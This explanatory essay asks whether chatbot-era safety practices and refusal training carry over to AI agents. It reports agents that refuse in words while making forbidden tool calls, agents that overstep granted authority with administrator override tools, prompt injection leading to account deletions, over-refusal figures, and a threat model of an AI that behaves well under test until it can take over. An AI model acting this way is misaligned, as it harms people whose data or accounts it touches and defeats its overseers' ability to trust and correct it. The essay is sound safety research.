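# Which safety practices carried over from chatbots to AI agents

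## The practices, the trained behaviours and what "carrying over" means

A chat assistant is a language model that answers a user in text and does not act on outside systems. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools such as a browser, an email account or a shell (the window in which programmers type commands to a computer). Both often use the same underlying model. Companies released chat assistants first, and between roughly 2019 and 2024 they learned a fair amount about doing so safely. They applied some of what they learned by training the models, above all to refuse harmful requests. They applied the rest to how they handle a release: who gets a new model first, who tries to break it beforehand, what rules users must accept, who watches for abuse, and what the company tells the public afterwards. The same companies now release agents. Whether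 the training or the release practices carried over better matters to anyone who hopes that small early problems with AI will prepare developers for larger ones.

### The same request to a chat assistant and to an agent

Suppose someone asks for the records of every patient in a drug trial and has no right to see them. A chat assistant can only reply in words. A bad reply might explain where a drug company keeps such records and how to get them, but a person would still have to act on the explanation and find a way into the database. An agent with access to the database can retrieve the records itself by sending a tool call, a structured command that a model uses to make software do something.

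In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested several models with requests of this kind, using mock databases and planted personal data. They point out that people can filter or ignore harmful text, while a forbidden tool call may do irreversible damage as soon as it runs. In one exchange, a model wrote that it had to follow data-protection protocols but also called the tools that fetch and export the records.

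A chatbot's wrong answers can also do harm. In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk he gave while working on policy at OpenAI, Shavit (2024) recalled the Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a passenger about a bereavement discount. The passenger relied on the answer to book a ticket, could not get the money back and sued. The judge rejected the airline's defence that the chatbot was responsible. But the harm still depended on the passenger reading the answer and buying the ticket. Shavit compared this with a hypothetical assistant that is asked for a California roll from a local restaurant and buys a non-refundable $2,000 plane ticket to Japan before anyone has a chance to catch the mistake.

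An agent also takes many steps on a task, and the whole sequence is called its trajectory. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, observes that rare errors compound over a long trajectory. If an agent gets each step right 99 times in 100, and the errors are independent, it finishes fifty steps without an error about 60% of the time and a hundred steps about 37% of the time. Real errors are seldom independent, and an agent can sometimes undo one, so these figures show only that longer trajectories are more likely to fail, not how much more likely. Steps that are routine individually can also cause harm in combination, so someone who checks each step on its own may find nothing wrong. In a drug company's office, for example, looking up a trial, exporting a table and sending an email are all routine, but together they can cause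 a data breach if the email goes to the wrong address.

An agent can also harm people who took no part in the conversation, such as the patients. A chat assistant can too, but usually through a person who intends the harm or has been deceived. An agent can do it alone, even when the user means no harm. Before OpenAI launched its browser agent Operator, it ran the model without safeguards on 100 everyday tasks. The *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the model's tests and safeguards at release, lists 13 errors. Eight were easy to reverse. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

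The line between chatbots and agents is blurry. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) counts any AI system as an agent if it can plan and carry out interactions with an open-ended environment, such as phone calls or online orders. Shavit and colleagues instead describe systems as more or less agentic, depending on how complex their goals and environment are, how well they adapt, and how little supervision they need. A chat assistant that searches the web before answering falls somewhere in between, but it is much less of an agent than one that can spend the user's money.

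### From GPT-2 to the agents of 2026

OpenAI's releases span the whole period and give a rough chronology.

- February to November 2019: OpenAI releases GPT-2, which writes paragraphs of text, in four sizes with the smallest first, a choice that Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, put down to worries about misuse.
- June 2020: developers and researchers begin to get access to GPT-3 through an interface on which they can build their own applications.
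- November 2022: ChatGPT brings the chat assistant to the general public. GPT-4 follows in March 2023.
- January 2025: Operator, which works a web browser by reading the screen and moving a cursor, goes to a small group of users.
- July 2025: ChatGPT agent arrives, able in the words of OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) to do work "using its own computer". It runs code as well as browsing, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes its safeguards as an expansion of Operator's.
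- September 2026: GPT-6 Astra goes out in stages, to a limited set of organisations first, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). Late in the month OpenAI introduces "dots", agents that can run around the clock on their own cloud computers, and says that it has held back an update, GPT-6.1 Astra.
- November and December 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) reports that dots are reaching subscribers on the $20-a-month plan.

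### Deployment practices and trained behaviours

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* divides the company's safeguards into changes to the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, and measures in the system around it, such as monitoring for rule violations. Under this division, a trained behaviour is a disposition the model acquires through training, and a deployment practice is something the organisation does around the model.

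Five such practices date from the chatbot years. Staged rollout means giving a system to few users, or giving it few powers, and widening access as results come in. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) recounts that, after GPT-2, the company started GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT as private betas. Red-teaming means having testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave before others do, and the same post lists it among the checks OpenAI made before a release. A usage policy is a provider's published rules on what its models may be used for. In OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs jointly urged every provider to have one. Abuse monitoring means looking for use that breaks the policy. For GPT-4, OpenAI used human reviewers and automated classifiers, which are programs that flag text likely to break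 the policy. Public reporting began as a recommendation by the same three companies that providers disclose what they learn about safety and misuse.

Reporting was the least developed of these practices. In March 2022 OpenAI was still "exploring opportunities" to share statistics on safety incidents. Threat-intelligence reports, in which a provider publicly describes malicious users it found and cut off, came later. So did pre-deployment testing by government institutes, which is similar to red-teaming but done by testers who do not work for the company.

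The practices rested on a policy that OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems and learning from each how to make the next one safe. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts this policy with the company's initial refusal to release GPT-2 in full, which OpenAI now considers too cautious given the model's apparent power. Whether or not that caution was excessive, releasing a model in stages is useful if people use the time between stages to work on safety. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes that time as an interval for monitoring malicious activity and studying potential harms.

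OpenAI's early experience with GPT-3 is a small example of this kind of learning. The company expected propagandists to run influence operations by generating long misleading articles, so it capped the length of outputs. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on violations. Meanwhile, OpenAI was catching people who used the model to promote dubious medical products or to play out racist fantasies, neither of which had figured much in its initial risk assessments. This is one company's account of one case, so it is weak evidence, but it shows how the process of testing defences and monitoring live use could outlast a particular technique even before agents came along.

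Refusing harmful requests is the trained behaviour with the longest record. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, but in GPT-4's system card OpenAI also called its safeguards "limited" and "brittle in some cases".

A second behaviour is putting the operator's instructions ahead of any in third-party text. The operator here is the business that sets a model up for its users, not OpenAI's product called Operator. A chat assistant mostly reads what its operator and user have written, so chat gave developers comparatively little practice at training this behaviour. An agent also reads web pages, emails and files by strangers, any of which may contain instructions. It has to treat those instructions as information and keep to what the operator and the user asked for.

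Honesty also requires more of an agent than of a chat assistant. Both should give true answers that don't pander to the user's opinions, but an agent should also report truthfully what it did while unobserved.

Some safeguards involve both the model and the organisation that deploys it. OpenAI trained Operator to ask the user for confirmation before it completes a purchase or sends an email, so asking is a trained behaviour, but the "watch mode" that pauses the agent when the user leaves a sensitive page is product design. A monitor may itself be a language model, but running one is a deployment practice because the safeguard is not trained into the model doing the task. Confirmations partly restore the human review that is lost when an agent acts for the user, though Shavit and colleagues warn that users who must approve many actions quickly will consider each one less. By December 2026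 OpenAI was advertising dots as less likely to ask for permission already given, while still checking before important actions. The value of this depends on which actions count as important.

### Three ways for an agent to go wrong

The trial records example has three versions. In the first, the user asks for records they have no right to see. In the second, an honest user asks for a summary of some documents, one of which contains a hidden instruction to send the records elsewhere. This attack, called prompt injection, hides instructions in material an agent reads in order to redirect it. In the third, nobody wants anything improper, but when the user asks about a single patient, the agent, trying to help, opens every patient's file.

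We can call these misuse, redirection and overstepping. Shavit and colleagues draw a similar division into abuses, vulnerabilities and failures. In the Operator card, OpenAI writes of a misaligned user, a misaligned website and a misaligned model. The last only loosely matches overstepping, because OpenAI meant a model that makes a harmful mistake, such as buying the wrong product. An agent may also overstep by doing its task competently but going beyond what anyone authorised in order to do so. The extreme case is agentic misalignment, in which an agent takes harmful action on its own account, against the wishes of those it works for. The GPT-6.1 Astra update also concerns overstepping. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization", and on how it communicates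 to the user about the work it has done.

The distinction matters because evidence about one failure is of little use in judging the others. Refusal is a defence against misuse. It does much less for an honest user whose agent has just read a poisoned web page, since that user asked for nothing objectionable. When an agent oversteps, there may also be no harmful request in the trajectory for it to refuse. Usage policies have the same limitation, because they bind the provider's customers but not the author of the web page, who never agreed to them, and it would be odd to say they bind the agent. Confirmations cover more of these failures, because a user who sees an email before the agent sends it can stop it regardless of why it is wrong.

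### Presence, change and effect

We can use three tests to judge whether a safeguard carries over from chat assistants to agents. The tests are presence (whether agents still have the safeguard), change (how much its makers had to alter it) and effect (whether it still prevents or catches harm).

Usage rules show how the answers can differ. The rules were present when Operator launched, because OpenAI's existing policies applied to it. The change was modest, since OpenAI only added guidelines explaining what the policies meant for an agent, for example that users must not have it impersonate other people without consent. The launch document could not show what effect the rules had, because at that point OpenAI could only describe what it intended to do about violators.

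Refusal, by contrast, carried over to some extent, with extra training. Operator refused 97% of harmful agentic tasks on OpenAI's internal test set. When OpenAI moved Operator to its newer o3 model in May 2025, it added training data made specifically to teach refusal of harmful agentic tasks, on top of o3's existing safety training. By September 2026, OpenAI listed the handling of harmful requests in agentic settings among GPT-6 Astra's improvements over its predecessor.

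Effect is the hardest of these to establish, and high scores can mislead in two ways. A model can score high by refusing too much. On a standard test set written for ChatGPT, Operator avoided needless refusals in 55% of cases, compared with 90% for the chat model GPT-4o. A test may also find no failures only because the testers did not look in the right place. OpenAI conceded in a clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

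Practices tend to get credit for existing, while researchers judge trained behaviours by how well they work. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a public catalogue of agents, records that the product has a policy and its developer has a safety framework, but not whether either has stopped anything. To test trained behaviours, researchers attack a model a few thousand times and publish the percentage of failures. Practices therefore look better almost automatically in a comparison, because a company can put a practice in place just by deciding to, but can't make a model reliable that way.

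A fairer comparison would also examine how well the practices worked, such as whether the first stage of a rollout revealed a problem that the company fixed before the second, or what share of abuse the monitoring caught. Companies will struggle to measure that share even in good faith, because they cannot count the abuse they missed. The comparison also favours the practices because experimenters often test a model with the surrounding safeguards switched off. A failure in the laboratory might not lead to harm in the world, where a monitor or a confirmation step could catch it.

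## Arguments from theory: what small early problems can and cannot teach

Three general arguments bear on whether release practices will outlast trained behaviours. OpenAI trusts iterative deployment, which would favour release practices. Shawn Li and Yue Zhao, computer scientists at the University of Southern California, think that refusal training is the wrong defence for agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for some two decades, thinks that lessons from survivable failures will not be enough once a failure could kill everyone. All three views could be right, in which case release practices will work better than refusal training for a while, and then neither will be enough.

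### Learning from each release

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI describes two routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all intellectual work at least as well as a person. On the discontinuous route, AI goes in one jump from solving toy problems to changing the world. Developers can then only rehearse for the jump, by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. On the continuous route, AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe. OpenAI used to expect the jump and now expects the series. Its argument for iterative deployment is roughly this:

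1. AI improves gradually, so each system resembles the one before it.
2. By releasing a system, developers discover failures that they did not predict.
3. They can correct these failures, and what they learn by doing so helps with the next system.
4. So releasing systems one after another makes later systems safer.

OpenAI makes stronger claims for the procedure than for particular techniques. It calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also allows for revisions to its Preparedness Framework, which guides how it weighs new capabilities against their risks, so that the framework can adapt as specific safety approaches become obsolete. If this is right, a company should expect to discard many of its defences but keep its ability to notice when they have stopped working.

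Small early failures can teach useful lessons only if someone sees them and the damage is small enough that people are still around, and still willing, to apply what they learned. The company must also be able to withdraw or change the system before the same failure happens many more times. OpenAI's page does not list these conditions, but *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company's account of how it paused and then restored access to a long-running model, credits limited use, monitoring and the ability to pause.

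Agents make it harder to learn from small early problems. When a chat assistant gives a bad answer, the user at least sees it. An agent that oversteps by opening every patient's file may still give a good answer, so the user has no reason to complain. The company finds out only if it reads the logs and knows which files the agent should have left alone. Agents can also repeat a mistake in thousands of accounts before anyone reads the first report.

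A company may be able to reverse a release without being able to undo the harm it caused. OpenAI can switch off an agent that it runs on its own computers, but nobody can restore patients' privacy once their records have leaked. The company still learns something from such a leak, because learning requires only that it can withdraw the system. Whether the lesson was worth having also depends on the harm to the patients.

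Even if AI improves gradually, the argument works only if progress is slow compared with how quickly a company can react. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, by a single author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who does not speak for the whole group, points out that forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the trend of past data. That trend may be steep. OpenAI itself expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s, and expects the transformation to start within a few years. If a company needs six months to discover and repair a new kind of failure, and a new model arrives every four months, the repairs will come too late even if progress is perfectly smooth.

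Capabilities can also grow smoothly while the possible harms increase suddenly. Connecting a model to an email account doesn't make it more intelligent, but it does let the model do more damage. The move from chat to agents is therefore a fair small test of OpenAI's argument, because the systems are similar but fail in different ways.

Even OpenAI's account of its own history is disputed. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, argues that the slow release of GPT-2, which OpenAI presents as the product of its old discontinuous view, was iterative deployment working as intended. In his account, nobody knew what effect the full model would have on the world, and OpenAI found out, while it could still turn the model off, that it happened to have none. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting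 its history. He also complained, according to Fortune (2025), that the page biases OpenAI towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

Brundage's complaint points to a gap in the argument. A company learns from releases, but this does not show that it should release any particular system, since it can also learn from internal trials. OpenAI says it may instead confine a risky model to secure settings or trusted users, or release only the model's outputs.

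### Harm in text and harm in action

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, think refusal is a technique that developers should have left behind. They call its use as a defence for agents a category error. Their argument goes as follows:

1. When a chat assistant does harm, the harm is in its text, so developers can train it to recognise such text and decline to write it.
2. When an agent does harm, the harm lies in a mismatch between the authority its action uses and the authority the user granted.
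3. The granted authority is absent from the text that the model reads.
4. So training cannot make an agent act safely, and something outside the model has to check its actions.

In their notation, the harm in an answer is a function of out(*a*), the text the model produces. For an action *a*, auth(*a*) is the authority it uses and *A* is the authority the user granted. The action is over-privileged when auth(*a*) is not a subset of *A*, meaning it uses at least one permission the user did not grant. The text of a command to delete user 7731 is harmless, but running the command may do harm, depending on who wanted the deletion and whether they were entitled to order it. Li and Zhao add a second source of harm, provenance, which is whether the instruction came from the user or from an untrusted source such as a retrieved document.

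Refusal is a crude tool for this because it is all or nothing. Usually the agent should do the task, but with only the permissions it requires, a rule security engineers call least privilege. Li and Zhao treat refusal as the extreme case in which the agent uses no permissions.

They judge an action on three coordinates and call it safe only if it has all three. Competence means accomplishing what the user wanted, restraint means staying within the authority granted, and resistance means obeying neither a malicious request nor a planted instruction. The table applies these coordinates to the trial records. In the first three rows, an honest user asks about one patient. In the fourth, an honest user asks for a summary of documents that contain a hidden instruction.

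| What the agent does | Competence | Restraint | Resistance | Refuse-or-comply score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the one file and answers | yes | yes | yes | pass |
| Opens every patient's file and answers | yes | no | yes | pass |
| Declines to open any file | no | yes | yes | fail |
| Writes the summary and also sends the records elsewhere | yes | no | no | fail |

The last column gives the usual safety score. Testers label each request benign or malicious and record whether the model refused it. Neither the label nor the refusal changes when the agent opens every file instead of one, so a score based only on those two facts stays the same. This is Li and Zhao's entire proof that such a score cannot detect excess authority, and it is correct. The score also doesn't properly credit the best response to the poisoned documents, which is to write the summary and ignore the instruction.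 If testers label the whole request malicious, an agent that does this fails for not refusing.

But the proof applies to only one way of scoring. Testers can record which tools an agent used as well as whether it refused, and developers can in principle train on that record too. *Mind the GAP* already checked for forbidden tool calls as well as refusals.

Li and Zhao's numbers all come from three earlier studies by their own group, which the paper reinterprets but does not independently confirm. In one study, models trained to reject prompt injection reacted to surface features of text. A single suspicious word raised needless refusals by up to 50%. In another, such models failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless multi-step tasks, compared with 3% for the model without that training. One of these models also followed planted instructions to delete accounts 78% of the time, in a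 case where the version without that training refused.

The remaining study, *FORTIS* (2026), tested whether agents choose the least powerful "skill", a package of instructions and code, that will do a job. It used no attacks and no special training. Even the strongest model chose wrongly for more than a third of requests, and least privilege was maintained from start to finish in under 15% of requests.

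The first two studies are about training against prompt injection, which differs from training a model to refuse a user's harmful request. They are some evidence that a trained defence can go badly wrong in an agent, but weak evidence about refusal in general. FORTIS is better evidence that overstepping is common in ordinary use, though it does not show why. Li and Zhao blame the missing information about authority, but they also note that powerful tools are often easier to call because they need fewer details filled in. Better-designed tools, or training that rewards agents for the narrower choice, might prevent some of the overstepping.

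The contrast between text and action is also less clear than they suggest. They count leaked secrets among the harms that lie in text, but whether a paragraph about a patient leaks a secret depends on who reads it. Showing it to a doctor on the trial is fine, but showing the same words to a journalist is a leak. Chat assistants have always had to handle some harms that depend on who is involved, and have done so imperfectly.

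Least privilege also does little to prevent misuse. A fraudster who has an agent send deceptive emails from his own account has granted it all the authority it needs. The agent shows full restraint by staying within that authority. It fails only in resistance, because it should have refused. Li and Zhao's case is strongest for agents that overstep and fairly strong for agents that someone has redirected, but it gives no reason to stop teaching agents to refuse fraudsters' requests.

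Li and Zhao make two claims that they regard as falsifiable. The first is that safety training can make a model less safe. One clear case is enough to establish this, and the account deletions would be such a case if they hold up. The claim is much harder to refute, because however many interventions prove harmless, another might still do damage. The second, bolder claim is that no training on inputs and outputs can make agents act safely, because the input lacks the necessary information. Training an agent that stays within its authority on unfamiliar tasks would refute this, and Anthropic's training results bear on whether that is possible.

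### What a model can know about its authority

The bolder claim depends on authority being absent from what the model reads, but it is often present. The business that deploys an agent can write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before anything else. The prompt might tell the agent to open only the file of the patient the user names and to send nothing outside the company. The input then specifies, at least in part, what the agent is authorized to do. *SkillScope* (2026), another study of agent skills, assumes this when it counts an action as over-privileged if the action falls outside the authority conveyed by the user's prompt or if the task does not need it.

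Li and Zhao's own example is awkward for their argument here. The model without the defence training declined to delete the account, and they say the training took away judgement the model already had. The model must have based that judgement on the text it was given. Perhaps it merely avoided deletions in general, but then the example is poor evidence that the training destroyed anything valuable.

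Agents also ignore information that they do have. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes a case in which a user wanted a setting changed on a test system. The agent immediately chose a tool whose name marked it as an administrator's override, although several ordinary tools would have worked. In another case, a small model tried to enrol a student with the ordinary tool, hit a temporary fault, and switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed all the rules. These choices are hard to explain by missing information. The models may instead have lacked a disposition to prefer the weaker tool, which is the kind of thing training is meant to instil.

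Still, a statement in a prompt may leave things out. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) observes that the authority a task needs can change as the agent discovers new subtasks, and that estimates made in advance can be too narrow or too broad. The model also cannot verify what it reads, because real and forged permissions are both just text.

Li and Zhao would therefore have a separate program compare each action with the grant, and then permit the action, narrow it or pass it to a human. But the program can do this only if someone can write the grant down, and anyone who can do that can also put the grant in the prompt. Li and Zhao partly concede this, because they list as an open problem how to specify authority for open-ended tasks and how much of it a system could infer.

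An external check does apply its rule the same way every time, and text on a web page cannot change that. This is a good reason to put the guarantee outside the model wherever someone can state the rule, but not to keep the rule from the model. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes making privilege a signal that the planning model can use. It also cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Nearly all the requests may have been reasonable, but if users had stopped reading them, passing hard cases to a human is a weak safeguard.

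If Li and Zhao are right that developers should rely mainly on external checks, then developers need a deployment practice that companies did not learn from chat assistants. Least privilege, for example, dates back to 1970s computer security. So even if refusal does fail in agents, that would not by itself show that habits from the chatbot years carried over. It might instead show that agents require an older habit that developers could neglect when they built chatbots.

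### When there is no second try

Everything so far assumes that people survive the failure and can use what it taught them. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that with sufficiently powerful AI they will not, and that they have to get it right on the "first critical try". The argument is this:

1. At some point developers will run AI that could disempower humanity if it tried.
2. If it does try, nobody gets to learn from the mistake.
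3. Until then developers can experiment only on AI without this power, and what they learn will not carry over well enough.
4. So no one should count on practices or training that developers refined on survivable failures.

He thinks early experiments teach something, but not enough. Critics often take him to mean that they teach nothing, which he denies in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026; "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence).

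One of his examples concerns the process of fixing problems after launch. NASA's engineers built the Viking 1 lander so that they could send it new software on Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact. The engineers had the ability to fix problems after launch, which advocates of iterative deployment want, but they lost it because of a software error, the kind of problem that updates were meant to fix. A company that relies on monitoring and rollback is in a similar position if an AI system can interfere with either.

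Yudkowsky also points to the Maginot Line. France began building these fortifications in 1929 with the First World War in mind, and they did not stop Germany in 1940. Readers replied that he misunderstands what the line was for, and that Germany also had only one try and succeeded. Analogies like these show that experience can mislead people, but not how badly it will mislead them about AI.

His better argument is that you cannot find out whether someone is trustworthy with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars, because they can tell which sum is worth stealing. An AI system that was capable of taking over and inclined to do so might likewise behave well in every test and at every stage of a rollout. Its developers would then see no failures to learn from, however diligently they looked, and high refusal rates would not show that the system was safe.

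*On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) argues that having to succeed on the first critical try is not in itself a reason to worry. Anyone who drinks from a bottle of water makes a critical try, in a sense, because they could not learn from discovering that it was poisoned, but poison is too unlikely to worry us. People have also done difficult things successfully the first time, such as landing on the moon, by practising in settings that were less dangerous but similar enough. The worry about AI must therefore be that no safe setting is similar enough, which is a separate claim that needs its own defence.

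Carlsmith also asks whether a critical try has to come at all. He looks for the point at which AI has a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower everyone. One system might have it alone, or several might have it if they worked together. Many systems might also bring about the same result without coordinating, if enough of them sought power within a certain period. He thinks people could plausibly prevent any single system from gaining such an advantage, though he is less hopeful about groups. When uncoordinated systems slip out of control, the outcome again depends on how quickly they do so relative to how quickly people can respond. People may regain control of one system before the next escapes if the escapes are six months apart, but they may not if the escapes happen within days of each other.

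The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that there is a critical try but expects experiments to teach a great deal before it. He argues that developers train AI continuously as its intelligence gradually increases, so they don't have to apply a method that works on weak systems directly to vastly stronger ones. They can also study deception in advance, in systems too weak to deceive successfully.

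Christiano concedes, however, that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force anyone to solve it until it is too late. This weakens the hope that small problems will prepare companies for large ones. Customers complain about an agent that buys the wrong ticket, but not about one that does excellent work and would misbehave only if it had more power. A company could therefore become very good at fixing what customers notice, through both its training and its safety practices, and learn little about the rest.

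Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) argues that developers who cannot solve alignment may still be able to catch and fix misalignment, much as bumpers in a bowling lane keep a beginner's ball out of the gutter. This approach is sensible as long as the safeguards are strong enough to constrain the model.

Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, with precautions, but he thinks OpenAI wrongly assumes that AI will remain a "mere tool", that economic life will stay recognisable, and that there will be no abrupt "phase changes". The "mere tool" assumption bears directly on agents. He expects competition to push people out of the loop as soon as they stop contributing to it, however carefully a company designs the product to keep them there. OpenAI advertises its dots as less likely to ask for permission that users have already given. This is consistent with his prediction, though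 asking for the same permission twice doesn't benefit users anyway.

Mowshowitz uses "phase change" to mean a point at which precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. He thinks the worst phase changes will come just as failures become more dangerous, because greater capability causes both. Adding more safeguards then helps less than one would hope. If four safeguards each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, only one attack in 10,000 gets past all four. But the skills that get an AI system past one safeguard will mostly get it past the others. If the four always fail together, one attack in ten gets through, the same as with a single safeguard. Mowshowitz thinks that in a crisis developers should count on perhaps one extra chance from such layers, not four.

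He also thinks iterative deployment is good only if a company uses it partly to work out when to stop. Small failures can give a company practice at stopping, but only if it sometimes stops when stopping is expensive.

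## Controlled experiments: does a refusal learned in chat stop a harmful action?

The simplest way to test whether refusal carries over is to give a model the same harmful request first as a chat assistant and then as an agent. Kumar, Lau and colleagues did this with GPT-4o in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents* (2024). In chat, GPT-4o complied with 12% of their harmful requests. When it ran a web browser and the testers asked directly, it complied with 74%, according to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025). The test set contained 100 harmful behaviours, so the agent pursued at least 62 that the chat model had refused. Cartagena and Teixeira report that it pursued 98 after people reworded the requests.

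The 74% is more informative than the 98%, because it required no trickery. *A Survey on Agentic Security* describes a similar result by Chiang and colleagues (2025), whose web agent did not refuse 46.6% of a set of malicious tasks. The underlying model had refused all of them in chat.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 malicious tasks, ranging from fraud to harassment, that each require two to eight tools. One task has the agent find someone who forges passports and email them an order. The score depends on how much of the task the agent completes, so an agent that agrees to help but does the task badly scores low. Mistral Large 2 scored 82.2% without a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safety training).

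Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded only that safety training "may" not fully transfer to agents. They were right to be cautious. High scores for agents show that the models fail to refuse malicious tasks, but the same models might also have agreed to help in chat. Experiments from 2026 better distinguish refusals that fail to transfer from refusals that were already missing in chat.

### Refusing in words while making the call

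Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models in February 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They set up mock tools for six kinds of workplace, including a drug company, a school and a law firm. For each workplace they wrote seven requests for data that the user should not have. Two were plain requests, and the other five used a jailbreak. They also wrote two legitimate requests for comparison.

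Each model received these requests under three system prompts. The neutral prompt contained only an instruction to help using its tools. The safety-reinforced prompt added an instruction to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool, and the tool-encouraging prompt included an instruction to call tools proactively. With repetitions and a few other variations, this gave 17,420 usable runs.

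A program checked whether the model had attempted any forbidden tool call, and separately whether its final message contained a refusal. A run counts as a "GAP" case if the model attempted a forbidden call but its final message contained a refusal and no personal data. About 4,500 of the improper requests came with the safety-reinforced prompt, and 219 of those runs, or roughly one in twenty, were GAP cases. Every model had some.

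These cases are hard to interpret because the final message comes after all the tool calls. An agent may have opened the patients' records, realised what they were and then declined to pass them on, in which case the refusal still kept the data from the user. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this possibility but argue that the call is itself the violation, because the query reaches the database as soon as the agent makes it. That argument is convincing for a call that deletes something or sends an email, but it seems too strict for a lookup whose results go no further than the model.

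Models more often simply complied than contradicted themselves in this way. Under the neutral prompt, five of the six models attempted a forbidden call and put personal data in their reply in 42% to 57% of runs, while Claude did so in 11%. But under the tool-encouraging prompt, one model, GPT-5.2, attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused in words. A company that monitored only the model's messages would have missed those attempts.

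The table shows how often each model attempted no forbidden call in response to an improper request.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety-reinforced | Tool-encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Changing the wording of the system prompt shifted these rates by 21 to 57 percentage points, with the smallest shift for Claude and the largest for GPT-5.2. A developer who tests an agent under one prompt may therefore learn little about how it will behave for a customer who writes a different one.

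Claude leads partly because it made fewer tool calls of any kind. Under the neutral prompt, it used no tools in 74% of these runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude mostly avoided tools rather than applying the rules better. But a model should also make no call when it refuses a harmful request. To tell good judgement from general reluctance, we would need to know how often Claude completed the legitimate requests, and the comparison runs measured only forbidden calls. DeepSeek's odd improvement under the tool-encouraging prompt is easier to explain, because it made about half as many calls, though it is unclear why.

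In some runs, a separate program blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from what the tools returned. Under the neutral prompt, this reduced leaks in every model, by 6 to 31 percentage points. It had no detectable effect on how often models attempted forbidden calls, though the experiment could have missed a difference of less than about 10 points.

Cartagena and Teixeira infer that enforcement catches harm but does not deter it. Their design made the lack of deterrence almost inevitable, because a model found out about the blocking only when the program denied one of its calls, and by then it had already made the attempt that counted against it. To test deterrence, they would have to tell the model about the rules in advance. The fall in leaks is the more useful finding, because it shows that an external check of the kind Li and Zhao recommend can work even when the model's own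 refusal has failed.

Relying on such a check can also go wrong. In one run, Claude recognised that the request was an attempt to manipulate it and resolved to follow good security practice. It then tried to read four production credentials, reasoning that the access controls would stop it if the user lacked permission. The controls did stop it, but the same calls would have succeeded in a run without enforcement.

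Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesise that models choose their words and their tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly shaped the words. This would explain why what a model says can differ from what it does. In their experiments, adding a few sentences about authorisation to the prompt raised the rate of safe behaviour in all six models, and more than doubled it in three. The process that chooses tool calls therefore responds to safety language, at least when that language is in the prompt, which limits how separate the two processes could be.

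These rates describe models from around the start of 2026. OpenAI says it has improved how GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests, but none of the experiments in this section tested that model.

### Comparing a chat run with a tool run

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts in groups of three. The prompts in each group express the same intention as a chat request, a request to a model with tools, and a more pressing request to a model with tools. Half of the groups, 384, are harmful. The researchers tested each of five open-weight models on all the groups. Open-weight models are those whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them.

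Let *R* be the set of harmful requests that a model refuses in chat, and let *U* be the set for which it makes an unsafe call when it has tools. Gupta and colleagues define conditioned divergence as

|*R* ∩ *U*| / |*R*|

or the share of chat refusals that did not carry over. Because the calculation starts from what the model refused, a model can't get a bad score just by refusing little in chat.

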